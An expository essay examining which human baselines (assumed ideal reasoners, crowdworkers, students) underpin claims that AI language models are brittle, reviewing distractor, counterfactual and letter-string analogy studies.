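# Which people serve as the human baseline when AI systems are judged brittle

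## How a human baseline supports the charge of brittleness

An AI system is called brittle when its accuracy drops sharply after a change to a problem that should not matter to someone who understands it. For example, renaming the people in a story problem or adding an irrelevant sentence does not change the right answer. When a system solves the original but fails the altered version, critics tend to conclude that it never understood the problem and was relying on some surface feature that usually accompanies the right answer. They usually base that conclusion on a comparison with people, who supposedly would not be troubled by the change.

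Jia and Liang (2017) gave one of the clearest examples of this argument in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They used SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, where every answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. One question asks which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. BiDAF, a neural network of the time, correctly answered John Elway. The researchers then added a sentence to the end of the paragraph about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the network changed its answer to Jeff Dean. Most readers feel sure they would not have made that mistake.

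Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. The machine fails after a change that leaves the right answer as it was.
2. People do not fail after the same change.
3. So the machine lacks an understanding that people have.

The human baseline, step 2, is the human result, measured or assumed, against which researchers judge the machine's result. Without it, they have shown only that a machine made mistakes on a more confusing version of a problem, which people who understand a subject perfectly well also do. Even Jia and Liang, who measured people, report only three numbers for them, compared with 48 for the sixteen programs they tested.

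### Who stands in for people

The claim about people is often just the author's intuition. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) lists machine failures that look absurd to people, including a champion trivia system that placed Toronto in America, an error that "elementary students might catch". That is a guess about schoolchildren, though probably a good one.

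An author can also compare the machine with an ideal reasoner, who never misreads, never gets bored and ignores irrelevant information. This is a good standard for correct answers, but the claim that people reason this way needs support. The philosopher Cameron Buckner has criticised the habit of making that claim without evidence.

Other baselines come from samples of real people. Many are crowdworkers, who do small tasks for pay through an online platform such as Mechanical Turk or Prolific, and others are students. Psychologists call a sample WEIRD when its participants come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and results from such a sample may not hold for other people. An author can also use only the best performers, either specialists or the participants who scored highest. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting how AI models do on chemical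 and biological tests, asks developers to state how many people took the human test, what qualifications they had and how the developers recruited them. Jia and Liang describe their human participants only as crowdworkers.

The choice of baseline already matters for the quarterback question and others like it. An ideal reader would score 100 with or without the extra sentence. The crowdworkers scored 92.6 on the unaltered paragraphs and lower once the sentence was added.

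A poor performance does not always show a lack of competence. Performance is what a person or system does on a given occasion, and competence is what it can do under good conditions. Firestone traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky and illustrates it with native English speakers who accidentally say "swimmed" though they know how to conjugate the verb. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, complain that researchers apply the distinction to language models in one direction only. Researchers question whether a model that scores well really has the ability, but they seldom ask whether something else got in the way when a model scores badly. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that had to fill in what was too big in a sentence about putting glow sticks in jars and needing larger jars. After a few rounds of internal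 computation, the model's answer was "jars", but after more rounds it was the correct "glow sticks".

Without a limit, this charity could excuse any failure. The limit has to come from further testing, by removing the suspected obstacle and seeing whether the failure goes away. Firestone's example is Nim, a chimpanzee whom researchers taught sign language because the vocal tract might be all that stops a chimpanzee from speaking. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax, which makes it much more believable that Nim lacked the competence. Firestone also offers three rules for keeping such comparisons fair. The move from step 2 to step 3 needs the same care for people and machines. Anyone who excuses a crowdworker's mistake because the crowdworker could have got it right should also ask whether the machine could have.

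### Accuracy level and accuracy drop

Brittleness concerns how far accuracy, the share of answers that are right, drops from the original version of a task to a changed version. A system that scores 50% on both versions is weak but not brittle. One that falls from 95% to 75% is brittle, even though it is more accurate on both versions. A fair test therefore compares the machine's drop with the human drop. Comparing only their scores on the changed version mixes brittleness with any weakness the machine already had on the original.

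*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead measures robustness as a ratio, A₁ divided by A₀, capped at 1. This ratio can disagree with the drop in percentage points. Suppose a machine falls from 40% to 30% and a group of people from 90% to 78%. The people have lost more points (12 against 10), but the machine has lost a larger share of its original score (25% against about 13%).

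Jia and Liang's results illustrate the difference between how high a score is and how far it falls. They first alter the question to ask about something else, for example by changing "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign". They then invent a fake answer of the right type and combine it with the altered question into a statement, such as "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Five crowdworkers independently correct the grammar of each statement, and three others discard any version that is still ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer. In the AddSent condition, the researchers try every surviving sentence (up to five) and keep the one that produces the worst answer. In AddOneSent, they add one surviving sentence at random.

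To produce the human scores, three crowdworkers saw each paragraph and question and copied out an answer, and the majority answer counted. The scores are F1 scores, used here as the measure of accuracy, which give partial credit for words shared with the right answer. The programs' average on AddOneSent and all the drops below were calculated from the published scores.

| | Original | AddSent | Drop | AddOneSent | Drop |
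|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 92.6 | 79.5 | 13.1 | 89.2 | 3.4 |
| Sixteen programs, average | 75.4 | 36.4 | 39.0 | 46.6 | 28.8 |

On AddOneSent, the programs score 42.6 points below the crowdworkers. They were already 17.2 points behind on the unaltered paragraphs, so brittleness accounts for the other 25.4 points.

Human scores drop on AddSent mostly because it keeps the worst of up to five attempts and people make random slips. If each trio of crowdworkers erred on 7.4% of items by chance, the probability that at least one of five trios would err on a given item is 1 − 0.926⁵, or about 32%, even without a distracting sentence. The actual shortfall from a perfect score was 20.5 points, presumably smaller because mistakes cluster on hard questions and some items had fewer than five sentences. A program that always gives the same answer to the same paragraph does not lose points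 this way. The crowdworkers' errors fit this account. When they were right on the original paragraph but wrong on the altered one, they took their answer from the added sentence in only 27.3% of cases, compared with 96.6% for the four programs that Jia and Liang studied most closely.

Jia and Liang are right to prefer AddOneSent for judging people, but the choice of scoring rule changed the drop in human scores almost fourfold. Two other choices favoured the crowdworkers. People had already screened the added sentences. The test needs this step, because a sentence that contradicts the answer is not irrelevant, but it also removes items likely to confuse people. Taking a majority vote of three also keeps many individual mistakes out of the human score. Neither choice seems nearly large enough to explain a gap of 25 points, so the judgment that the programs of 2017 were brittle stands.

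### The same test since 2017

That verdict no longer describes machines in general well. *Models in the Loop* (2021) reports in an appendix that the language model ELECTRA-Large, trained only on ordinary SQuAD questions, scores 94.4 on the original test and 89.0 on the altered paragraphs of AddOneSent. The best version of another model, RoBERTa-Large, had extra training on questions written to fool such systems and scores 94.9 and 90.1. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (2023) reports 89.1 on AddOneSent for a third model, DeBERTa-large. These scores on the altered paragraphs show that machines had caught up with the crowdworkers of 2017 or slightly passed them. Their scores still dropped more, by 5.4 points for ELECTRA and 4.8 for RoBERTa, against 3.4 for the humans. On these figures, the best RoBERTa model is more brittle than the crowdworkers even though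 it scores higher on the altered paragraphs. A difference of a point or two is weak evidence, however, because the tests were run years apart on item sets that may not match exactly.

A small drop in score does not prove understanding either. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on paragraphs with distracting sentences, and its AddSent score rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence to the front of the paragraph and changed the set of fake answers, the retrained network scored 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph and the few fake names it had seen in training.

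Large language models also started out with a weakness here. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) added four plausible fake paragraphs to reading questions, and GPT-4's score fell from 91.1 to 77.0. Recent models do much better on average, at least with text that is plainly irrelevant. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of random made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks, with step-by-step reasoning off or at its lowest setting. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any benchmark, and GPT-5.4's by no more than 2.1.

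Those averages hide larger changes on individual questions. On one benchmark of professional and academic questions, GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 points overall, but it lost an average of 26.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions and did better on some others. Even a little reasoning sharply reduced this instability but did not eliminate it. A definition of brittleness based only on the net drop misses these changes, and they would be hard to measure in people. Zhang and colleagues sampled each question twenty times with the made-up words and twenty times without, whereas a person would remember a question after answering it once.

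Gibberish is also easy to recognise, whereas Jia and Liang's sentences resembled the question. In *QMFOL* (2026), which adds up to 20 distracting rules to logic problems, GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort and Gemini 3.1 Pro are among the models that decline least. The smaller Qwen3-32B drops by 26.39%, while a control with longer prompts but without those distractors barely affects it. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) finds similar unevenness among open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Several keep perfect accuracy with 128 irrelevant rules in the prompt, but a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 falls to 65% with 64.

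The worst recent figure comes from *Lost in the Noise* (2026), which reports performance drops of up to 80% in state-of-the-art models across tests with random documents, unrelated chat histories and deliberately misleading passages. The 80% figure is the extreme, and some of the failures involve a model trusting bad output from a tool it was supposed to use. A person given the wrong file by a colleague may make mistakes too. We would need to test people on the same material to know how much their performance drops, and the same is true for the smaller losses in the other tests.

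### Three claims that a failure may support

Suppose the machine's drop is larger than the human one. Critics use that finding to support at least three claims, which are easy to confuse.

Jia and Liang take the programs' failures as evidence that the programs match patterns, whereas a human reader would understand the text. A different claim is that the machine works unlike a human mind. Firestone is mainly interested in this second claim, and he separates it from the question of whether a machine is truly intelligent and from the engineer's aim of building one. The separation matters because a system could be competent without working as humans do. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a model that adds numbers with a general method that no human uses, and they see no reason to deny that it can add.

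The remaining claim is that the system is unfit for a job. Rabanser and colleagues worry about a software agent that fails when a database returns its columns in a new order, or when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". A company deciding whether to deploy the agent can care about these failures without having a view about minds. Each of the three claims may need a different human baseline.

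## Assumed people and tested people

Critics can make claims about what people would do without testing anyone, and they tend to assume very capable people. Cameron Buckner thinks this habit distorts comparisons between people and machines. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) examines four common complaints about deep neural networks, the many-layered programs behind most modern AI: that they need too much data, that they are brittle, that nobody can see how they reach their decisions, and that they exploit loopholes in a task instead of solving it. He argues that in all four cases critics measure the machine against an inflated picture of human competence, a bias he calls anthropofabulation.

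### Buckner's argument

Anthropofabulation combines two mistakes. The first is defining an ability by the way humans exercise it. For instance, anyone who assumes that a mental map has to come from sight would miss the maps that bats and dolphins may build from echoes. The second is exaggerating how well people perform. Buckner attributes this to introspection and cultural tradition, which both suggest that people reason dispassionately, know their own motives and need no help from their surroundings. He cites a long line of psychological research that casts doubt on all three claims.

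Premise by premise, his argument goes as follows:

1. Critics deny a machine some ability because it falls short of people in a particular respect.
2. They take their picture of people from introspection and common sense, without measuring anyone.
3. Measurement shows that people fall short in the same respect, or that they succeed only with help the machine did not get.
4. A shortcoming that people share cannot show that machines differ from people.
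5. So the critics have not shown that machines and brains work in fundamentally different ways.

Buckner concludes only that these complaints fail to show that the networks are alien, and does not claim that they are intelligent. The argument depends mostly on the claim that real people fall short too, which needs separate evidence for each ability.

His evidence varies in strength, and the clearest examples come from research on animals. In some experiments, children sat on a caregiver's lap, while chimpanzees were tested behind Plexiglas with strangers. The children also dealt with members of their own species and familiar kinds of objects, and the chimpanzees did not. An experimenter who assumes that human intelligence doesn't depend on a caregiver's reassurance is unlikely to notice that the two groups took different tests.

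Buckner's reply about data is weaker. Critics point out that AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, played over 100 million games against versions of itself, whereas Lee cannot have played more than 50,000. Buckner answers that we undercount human experience. People take in roughly ten to twelve distinct images a second, so ten minutes with a new toy gives an infant at least 6,000 views of it, and the brain replays memories during sleep. He puts the fair total in the tens of thousands but admits it is hard to say what should count. Lee's brain would still have had to replay each of his games about 2,000 times to match AlphaGo's total.

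Buckner discusses pictures that fool image-recognition networks. Some of them look like meaningless patterns to people, yet a network confidently labels them as everyday objects. When researchers made people choose from a list of labels, as the network has to, people could predict the network's choice with high accuracy. The network may have detected a real resemblance and had no way to answer "none of these". The result is good evidence that the original comparison was unfair.

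Buckner has a weaker answer for the photograph of a panda that a network labelled a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence, after changes too small for people to see. People do not obviously share that failure. He mentions disputed evidence that altered images can fool people too, but relies more on findings that the network was using image features that help to classify natural photographs. This may well excuse the network by casting doubt on human vision as the standard, but it does not show that people make the same mistake.

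Buckner left language and causal reasoning out of his argument, though he expected the same bias to affect debates about both. Those debates now concern language models, and some claims made in them about people remain untested.

### A benchmark without a human score

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight language models on 100 brainteasers, with five in each of 20 categories built around a particular trap. One question asks whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street. The answer is to drive, because the car has to get there too. Another asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the solution or call the provider. Tang's design rule was that an average adult should answer correctly within seconds. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, got 80.3% right, and GPT-4o got 39.7%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since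 released stronger models.

Tang asserts that every human immediately sees that the rental car needs driving, and that any child could answer the questions in the two hardest categories, where the models averaged 40%. Tang claims to expose a gap between models and people but tested only the models, and lists the lack of a formal human baseline as a limitation.

The assumption is probably right about the rental car, but it seems much less likely to hold for other categories. One covers misconceptions from "folk physics", which are by definition mistakes that ordinary people make. Others exploit people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth, to follow the framing of a question, or to assume that a surgeon is a man. The models averaged 95.0% on the growth questions, and a random sample of adults might well do worse.

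Human answers would also help to check the questions. No model answered three of the 100 correctly on any attempt, which Tang attributes to blind spots that the models share, but the official answers may instead be debatable. Shared blind spots would be the better explanation if nearly all adults gave the official answers within seconds, whereas if adults disagreed, the problem would be in the questions.

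Even a perfect human score would not show that people have more common sense than models in general, because Tang drew the categories from known failures of language models, including a viral question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash. The test can show that models make these mistakes, but someone could equally build a test from questions that models answer easily and people get wrong.

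Most of *BrainBench*'s results are accuracy levels with no unaltered version to compare them with, so it does not measure brittleness directly either. Its nearest thing to a brittleness test is a translation of the questions into Chinese, which should not matter to a model that understands both languages. Average accuracy fell from 66.6% to 64.0%. GPT-5.4 with extended thinking lost 8.3 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 without it gained 6.0. Tang reports ten attempts at each question, but the published totals of 300 answers per model imply three, so a difference of a few points may be noise.

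### Everyday problems that people get wrong

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, did test people, on problems that look about as easy as Tang's. They used 433 problems in 11 categories, each a tiny story with a blank and two ways to fill it. In one, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader chooses whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Some problems ask for the outcome of an event, while others give the outcome and ask for the cause.

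The researchers recruited 162 workers on Mechanical Turk in January 2025. They dropped 20 who had failed more than one of five attention checks (easy items for finding participants who are not reading) or who averaged less than a second per answer. The remaining 142 people, who answered 55 problems each, had an average accuracy of 0.71. With only two options, pure guessing would give 0.50. Accuracy varied a lot between categories:

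| Kind of problem | Example | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An action changes an object | Ali pours water into a cup. Is the cup wet or dry? | 0.92 |
| An action leaves an object unchanged | An empty glass is on the table and Ali fills the sink. Is the glass wet or dry? | 0.79 |
| Ali's view of a distant place | Ali faces away from Chicago, then turns 180 degrees. Is Chicago in front or behind? | 0.75 |
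| Ali's view of a nearby object | A painting is to Ali's left and Ali turns left. Is it in front or behind? | 0.67 |
| Compass direction of a distant place | Chicago is north of Ali, who turns around. Is it now north or south? | 0.64 |
| Compass direction of a nearby object | A box is east of Ali, who turns around. Is it now east or west? | 0.58 |

Changing a single word could make both people and models fail. When Ali turns on the stove, both do well if the soup is on the stove. If the soup is on the table, the intended answer becomes "colder", and both do badly. Both can also work out where Ali must be standing if Ali pushes a wagon and it moves, but they tend to go wrong when Ali pushes on the wagon while sitting in it.

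In those examples the new word changes the right answer, so they test whether someone notices a difference that matters. Studdiford and Lupyan also tested changes that should not matter. When coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, 79% of people give the intended answer that the coffee gets colder, but fewer than 1% give the equivalent answer when "coffee" is replaced with "stew". This drop of at least 78 points is twice the average drop for Jia and Liang's programs on AddSent, though it comes from one striking item rather than an average over many. Other effects are much smaller. People are only six points better at compass directions when the landmark is a city than when it is a nearby object, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two scores overlap slightly.

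The researchers compared these results with the answers of 46 language models. The best match was gemma-4-12b, a fairly small open-weight model from Google with an accuracy of 0.61. The researchers sorted the problems into 22 groups by category and by whether the blank was in the cause or the outcome. Across those groups, the model's preference for the right answer correlated with human accuracy at r = 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

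That figure overstates the resemblance on individual problems. Averaging over a category removes much of the variation between problems, and gemma-4-12b was the best match out of dozens of candidates. Within a category the match is only moderate, and on the extra problems that differ only in irrelevant content, such as coffee and stew, the correlation is 0.40. Still, a weaker link between human and machine accuracy on individual problems holds across the 42 open-weight models. It remains after controlling for how common the word sequences are and how well GPT-2, a small early language model, predicts the text. Familiar wording alone therefore does not seem to explain the link.

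### Whether the participants were paying attention

These errors might have come from bored crowdworkers. To check, Studdiford and Lupyan recruited a second group of 70 people, though their methods section says 49. Participants later saw each problem they had missed again, and had to justify their answer after the second attempt. Accuracy on the two attempts correlated at r = 0.60, and people defended some of their wrong answers.

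This correlation alone cannot rule out inattention, because somebody who never reads the problems will do badly both times. In a further analysis that allowed for differences between participants and between problems, the researchers estimated that a wrong answer the first time multiplied the likelihood of a wrong answer the second time by 3.84. That is more persuasive, but if participants were retested only on problems they had answered wrongly, it is unclear what the researchers compared those problems with.

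The stew problem gives better evidence. It has two options, so participants who lapse, meaning they answer without engaging with the question, would still be right half the time. If even a tenth of participants had lapsed, about 5% of all answers would have been right by luck. Fewer than 1% were right, so almost everyone must have read the problem and preferred "warmer".

Studdiford and Lupyan also checked whether some of the participants were language models, which would make a resemblance to language models unsurprising. Answers from bots should have formed a separate cluster that matched the models unusually well, but they found no sign of one.

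### More accurate and less human

Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 (0.90) and GPT-5.2 (0.87), scored much higher than the participants. But their pattern of right and wrong answers matched the human pattern less closely than gemma-4-12b's did, because they avoided mistakes that people often made.

With the measured human baseline of 0.71, a model that keeps getting more accurate eventually becomes less humanlike. An imagined baseline hides this possibility, because if people got everything right, as Tang supposes, each gain in accuracy would make a model more humanlike. The difference matters to a psychologist who wants a model of the human mind, but it is no reason to say that the more accurate system understands less.

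DeepSeek-R1 was also somewhat like the participants. It writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it tended to write more about the problems that people got wrong. Those problems seem to have been harder for it too, even though it usually solved them.

### Whether people would succeed with time and care

A skeptic could say that the participants were answering casually, and that people would solve such problems if they took their time. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, suggest something similar about other tasks. They changed a rule in each of 11 tasks on which language models did well. The models had to add in base 9 instead of base 10, for example, or judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4 and three other models consistently did worse under the new rules, and accuracy in arithmetic sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

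Wu and colleagues think people might also do worse under new rules if time was short, but not necessarily if they had "ample time to reason and revise". They hypothesise that people have the competence to adapt to new rules but sometimes need time to perform well.

"Reasoning or Reciting?" did not test its hypothesis about human performance. Its main text reports no human scores on the 11 tasks, and the people thanked for helping with the evaluation judged the models' drawings. The paper cites research in which people quickly imagine how events might have gone differently. That research makes the hypothesis plausible, but it does not show how long an ordinary adult needs to add in base 9 or how many mistakes remain.

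They assumed that people would do well under more generous conditions, but they tested whether the models would. They asked the models to think step by step, and in the arithmetic task they gave GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples. The extra help narrowed the gap between its performance in base 10 and in most other bases but didn't close it.

The main finding of Wu and colleagues does not depend on that assumption, because their evidence comes from the models alone. They infer that the models rely partly on habits learned from common versions of a task. The models added better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, so the models had probably seen them more often. Programmers might show the same pattern. If so, it would be a poor way to tell people from machines, but it would still be evidence about how the models work.

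The retest gives a little evidence about how time and care affect people's answers to everyday problems. Participants could read each story for as long as they liked before pressing a key to see the options, and they still made errors on a second look. A proper test would pay the same people for accuracy, encourage them to draw a diagram or check their answers, and measure how far their score rose from 0.71. It would probably rise for compass directions, where a sketch can show the answer. Studdiford and Lupyan say that people can step back and recognize a mistake, but they do not report how often that happens.

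Machines should get whatever allowance people get. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, an earlier draft of Buckner's argument, makes this point using the distinction psychologists draw between quick intuition and slow reflection. It objects to comparing a network's intuitive judgment with a person's reflective one. The open-weight models in the everyday study gave something close to a snap judgment, since the researchers recorded which of two options each model favoured without letting it reason first. DeepSeek-R1 did reason first and scored 0.90. We do not yet know what people would score if they answered carefully.

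### What a shared failure proves

Suppose that people really do fail on these problems, and that carelessness does not explain it. Three claims that each look reasonable then conflict:

- Anyone who fails after a change that should not matter does not understand the problem.
- People fail after such changes.
- People understand ordinary things like soup and stoves.

These claims cannot all be true. Studdiford and Lupyan give up the claim that failure shows a lack of understanding, because applying it consistently would mean that people do not really reason either. Without that claim, a critic cannot conclude that an AI system lacks understanding just because it failed.

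How far human errors excuse a machine's depends on the size of each. Jia and Liang's crowdworkers also made mistakes, but so many fewer than the programs that their mistakes would hardly have excused the programs. In the everyday study, irrelevant content affected gemma-4-12b even more than it affected people, so a critic can still ask what explains the difference.

People and machines that share a failure may also fail for different reasons. In the stew example, people may assume that the story mentions the stove because Ali means to heat the stew on it. That is a sensible way to read a story, and it makes "warmer" a defensible answer. Coffee is different because people seldom heat it on a stove. A language model might give the same answer about the stew because it has read many recipes in which a lit stove leads to hot stew, without considering what Ali intends, or because it has learned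 to interpret stories much as people do.

Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that their problems are somewhat ambiguous, so they ask only for the more likely option. But if the charitable reading of the stew problem is right, neither side has made much of a mistake. The answer key is based on an assumed ideal reader who takes every sentence literally.

To find out what drives the models' answers, the researchers examined attention heads, the components that pass information between the words of a text. For each problem, they wrote some versions with a change that matters, such as moving a painting from north to south of Ali, and others with a change that does not, such as replacing the painting with a mountain. They copied a head's activity from one version into the model while it processed the original, and measured how far the model's answer shifted. This separated heads that respond mainly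 to a story's content from those that respond mainly to its structure.

Switching off the attention heads that respond to content made gemma-4-12b's answers much less like people's, while switching off those that respond to structure had less effect than switching off heads at random. Fourteen other models gave similar results. The researchers conclude that these models resemble people because they match patterns, and that people probably do the same.

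The part about models has decent support, but switching off the content heads also lowered the models' accuracy, so general damage may explain some of the lost resemblance. The part about people is an inference from similar answers, because nobody can run this experiment on a person. The researchers also could not look inside GPT-5.2, so they do not know whether its better score comes from more abstract reasoning or from better patterns.

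It would be an even bigger mistake to conclude from a shared failure that the machine understands, because the shared failure only removes one argument against understanding. A crude program that always picked the more familiar ending would also answer that the stew gets warmer, without knowing anything about kitchens. To show that the machine understands, we would need to test it on many problems, including ones where the familiar ending is wrong.

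That leaves the option of accepting that people do not understand these things either. For some of the problems this is quite believable. An accuracy of 0.58 on the compass direction of nearby objects is barely better than guessing, and many adults may have a poor grasp of compass directions indoors. It is much harder to believe that people do not understand stoves, because those who get the stew problem wrong do well when the soup is on the stove and mostly say that coffee on the table gets colder. We also cannot say that only the people who failed lack understanding, because almost nobody gave the intended answer.

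A critic could define real understanding as never being misled by irrelevant content and consistently say that machines fall short of it, but could then no longer claim that people meet it. Buckner discusses a similar standard from Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, who hold that "real" learning requires a learner to demonstrate what it has learned with formal definitions, as a mathematics student does in a proof. Buckner points out that, by this standard, children do not really learn to walk or talk.

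## Students and crowdworkers in the dispute over letter-string analogies

Even when researchers test people instead of guessing what they would do, the baseline can depend on which people they test. In a dispute over letter-string analogies between 2022 and 2025, three research groups gave much the same puzzles to people and to OpenAI's language models. One group found that GPT-3 did better than students, and another found that it did worse than crowdworkers, although GPT-3's scores were nearly the same in both studies.

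### How the puzzles work

A letter-string analogy shows one string of letters changing into another and asks for the same change to a new string. If a b c d becomes a b c e, what should i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter has moved one place along the alphabet. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed these puzzles in the 1980s as a simplified setting for studying how people make analogies.

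The altered version uses an alphabet in an unfamiliar order, and the solver can see the whole alphabet. One such alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n and ends p d i c s e.

If b f z t becomes b f z n, then p d i c should become p d i s, because in this alphabet n comes straight after t and s comes straight after c. The rule is the same as in the first puzzle. Someone who understands it should be able to apply it to any ordering of the alphabet, so a large drop in accuracy would count as brittleness.

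Replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet is one of six changes the researchers used. The others add the next letter to the string, replace the first letter with the one before it in the alphabet, delete a repeated letter, correct a letter that is out of sequence, or sort a jumbled string. In the simplest puzzles, the second string differs from the first only in its letters. In harder ones, it may also run backwards, double every letter or have an x after each letter, and some puzzles combine up to three of these complications.

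None of these puzzles has a single right answer. Someone who answers i j k e to the first one may be following the rule "replace the last letter with e", which fits the example equally well. The researchers who began the dispute decided by intuition which answers to count as correct, and their critics kept the same answer key so they could compare results.

### GPT-3 against students

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 57 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who took part online for course credit. After instructions and one example, each student did 28 puzzles in random order. Six were of the simplest kind, and the rest had complications or used everyday words such as "cold", "cool" and "warm". The researchers report no attention checks and no exclusions for this task.

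GPT-3 did better than the students, both overall and on the simplest puzzles. In each comparison, its odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times theirs, so if the students had been right half the time, GPT-3 would have been right about 64% of the time. GPT-3 also tended to do worse on the kinds of puzzle that the students found harder, with a correlation of r = 0.70 between their accuracies. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had an "emergent" ability to reason by analogy, acquired without direct training.

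All of these puzzles used the ordinary alphabet, so the study compared GPT-3's accuracy with the students' but did not show how far either would drop if the alphabet changed.

### The critics change the alphabet

Letter-string puzzles appear on a number of websites, so GPT-3 might have seen similar ones in training. Hodel and West (2024) raised this objection in *Response* and tested it by changing the rules, as Wu and colleagues do in their "counterfactual" tasks. Hodel and West used the shuffled alphabet above and also widened the step between letters from one place to two, so that a b c d becomes a b c f.

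Hodel and West showed their GPT-3 results to the original study's first author, one of whose main objections was that people would also find the new puzzles much harder. They then tested 121 University of Washington undergraduates, who took part online for extra course credit. They adapted the UCLA instructions and added an example that introduced the shuffled alphabet. Each student did 18 simple puzzles: six originals, six with the wider step, and six with both the wider step and the shuffled alphabet. They report no attention checks or exclusions.

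The students did about equally well on all three versions, so the objection was wrong about them. GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six kinds of puzzle when both changes applied. It did about as well as the students only on puzzles that required deleting or rearranging letters already in the string. Hodel and West concluded that its earlier success probably came from similar puzzles in its training data.

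They tested people to check that the altered puzzles were still reasonable, not to set a score that GPT-3 had to reach. They point out that adults would presumably beat children at these puzzles, and nobody would conclude that children cannot reason about new problems. Checking the puzzles this way is a good use of a human baseline because it depends less on how able the participants are. If the same students do as well on the altered puzzles as on the originals, the alteration has not made the puzzles harder for everyone.

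Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, recruited 136 crowdworkers through Prolific. All spoke English as a first language, had a perfect approval record and lived in the UK, the US, Australia, New Zealand, Canada or Ireland. They earned $7 and were warned that they would lose it if they failed the two attention checks. The researchers rejected two people for failing. After seeing one solved example, each worker did 14 simple puzzles. Some puzzles used the ordinary alphabet, some used an alphabet with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and some replaced the letters with symbols.

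Across all these alphabets, people got 75.3% right, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. Human accuracy stayed roughly level regardless of how many letters had moved. The models' accuracy fell with the shuffled alphabets and fell sharply again with the symbols. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked the general ability that people showed. Their crowdworkers beat the models even with the ordinary alphabet, which contradicted the original study.

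A second paper, Lewis and Mitchell (2024), *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reports on 263 Prolific workers, apparently including the first group, and adds the harder puzzles. People's lead was smaller on these puzzles. With three complications, people got 26.0% right and GPT-4 got 19.5%. Neither did much worse when the alphabet changed, perhaps because both already scored so low. People were not always robust either, as their accuracy on puzzles with one complication fell substantially when symbols replaced the letters.

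The second paper also helps address the concern that the comparison was unfair because people had seen a solved example and the models had not. Lewis and Mitchell tried a prompt close to the human instructions, including the solved example, but the models did better with a shorter prompt, so the published scores are based on the shorter one.

The answer key marked some valid answers wrong for both people and models. Lewis and Mitchell examined samples of wrong answers and found that 38.59% of the human ones followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 22% for GPT-4 and 5.81% for GPT-3. If those shares held for all the wrong answers, accepting alternative rules would raise people's scores from about 75% to 85% and GPT-4's from 45% to 57%. The estimate is rough because the researchers sampled the models' mistakes evenly across kinds of puzzle, but it suggests that the strict key accounts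 for very little of the gap between people and GPT-4.

### Analogy or counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that their critics had tested something else. Their argument goes as follows:

1. To solve a puzzle in a shuffled alphabet, the solver has to convert letters into positions in the list.
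2. Finding those positions requires precise counting.
3. Language models are bad at counting.
4. So they may fail these puzzles even if they can reason by analogy.

If this is right, a model should do much better with help counting. Webb and colleagues used Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet to test a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu recruited new people for comparison, this time on Prolific, and described the procedure in a 2024 preprint of their reply. One group of 99 did puzzles with a step of one place, and a separate group of 97 did puzzles with a step of two. All spoke fluent English and earned $3 for a session of at most ten minutes. The researchers told them to turn off music and other distractions, and showed them an example that did not use the shuffled alphabet. Each person did six puzzles and one attention check, which everybody passed.

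Without code, GPT-4 got 21.7% right, far below the human score. With code, its accuracy was not detectably different from people's. It ran code without being told to, and only to find the letters' positions. When the researchers told the same system not to run code, its accuracy fell to 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code and not the rest of the set-up. Letting GPT-4 reason in words before answering helped a little, but it still scored well below people.

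A more direct test also suggested that GPT-4 had trouble counting. When the researchers asked it how far apart two letters were in a shuffled alphabet, using gaps of no more than two places, it was right 10.8% of the time, which is worse than picking one of the possible gaps at random.

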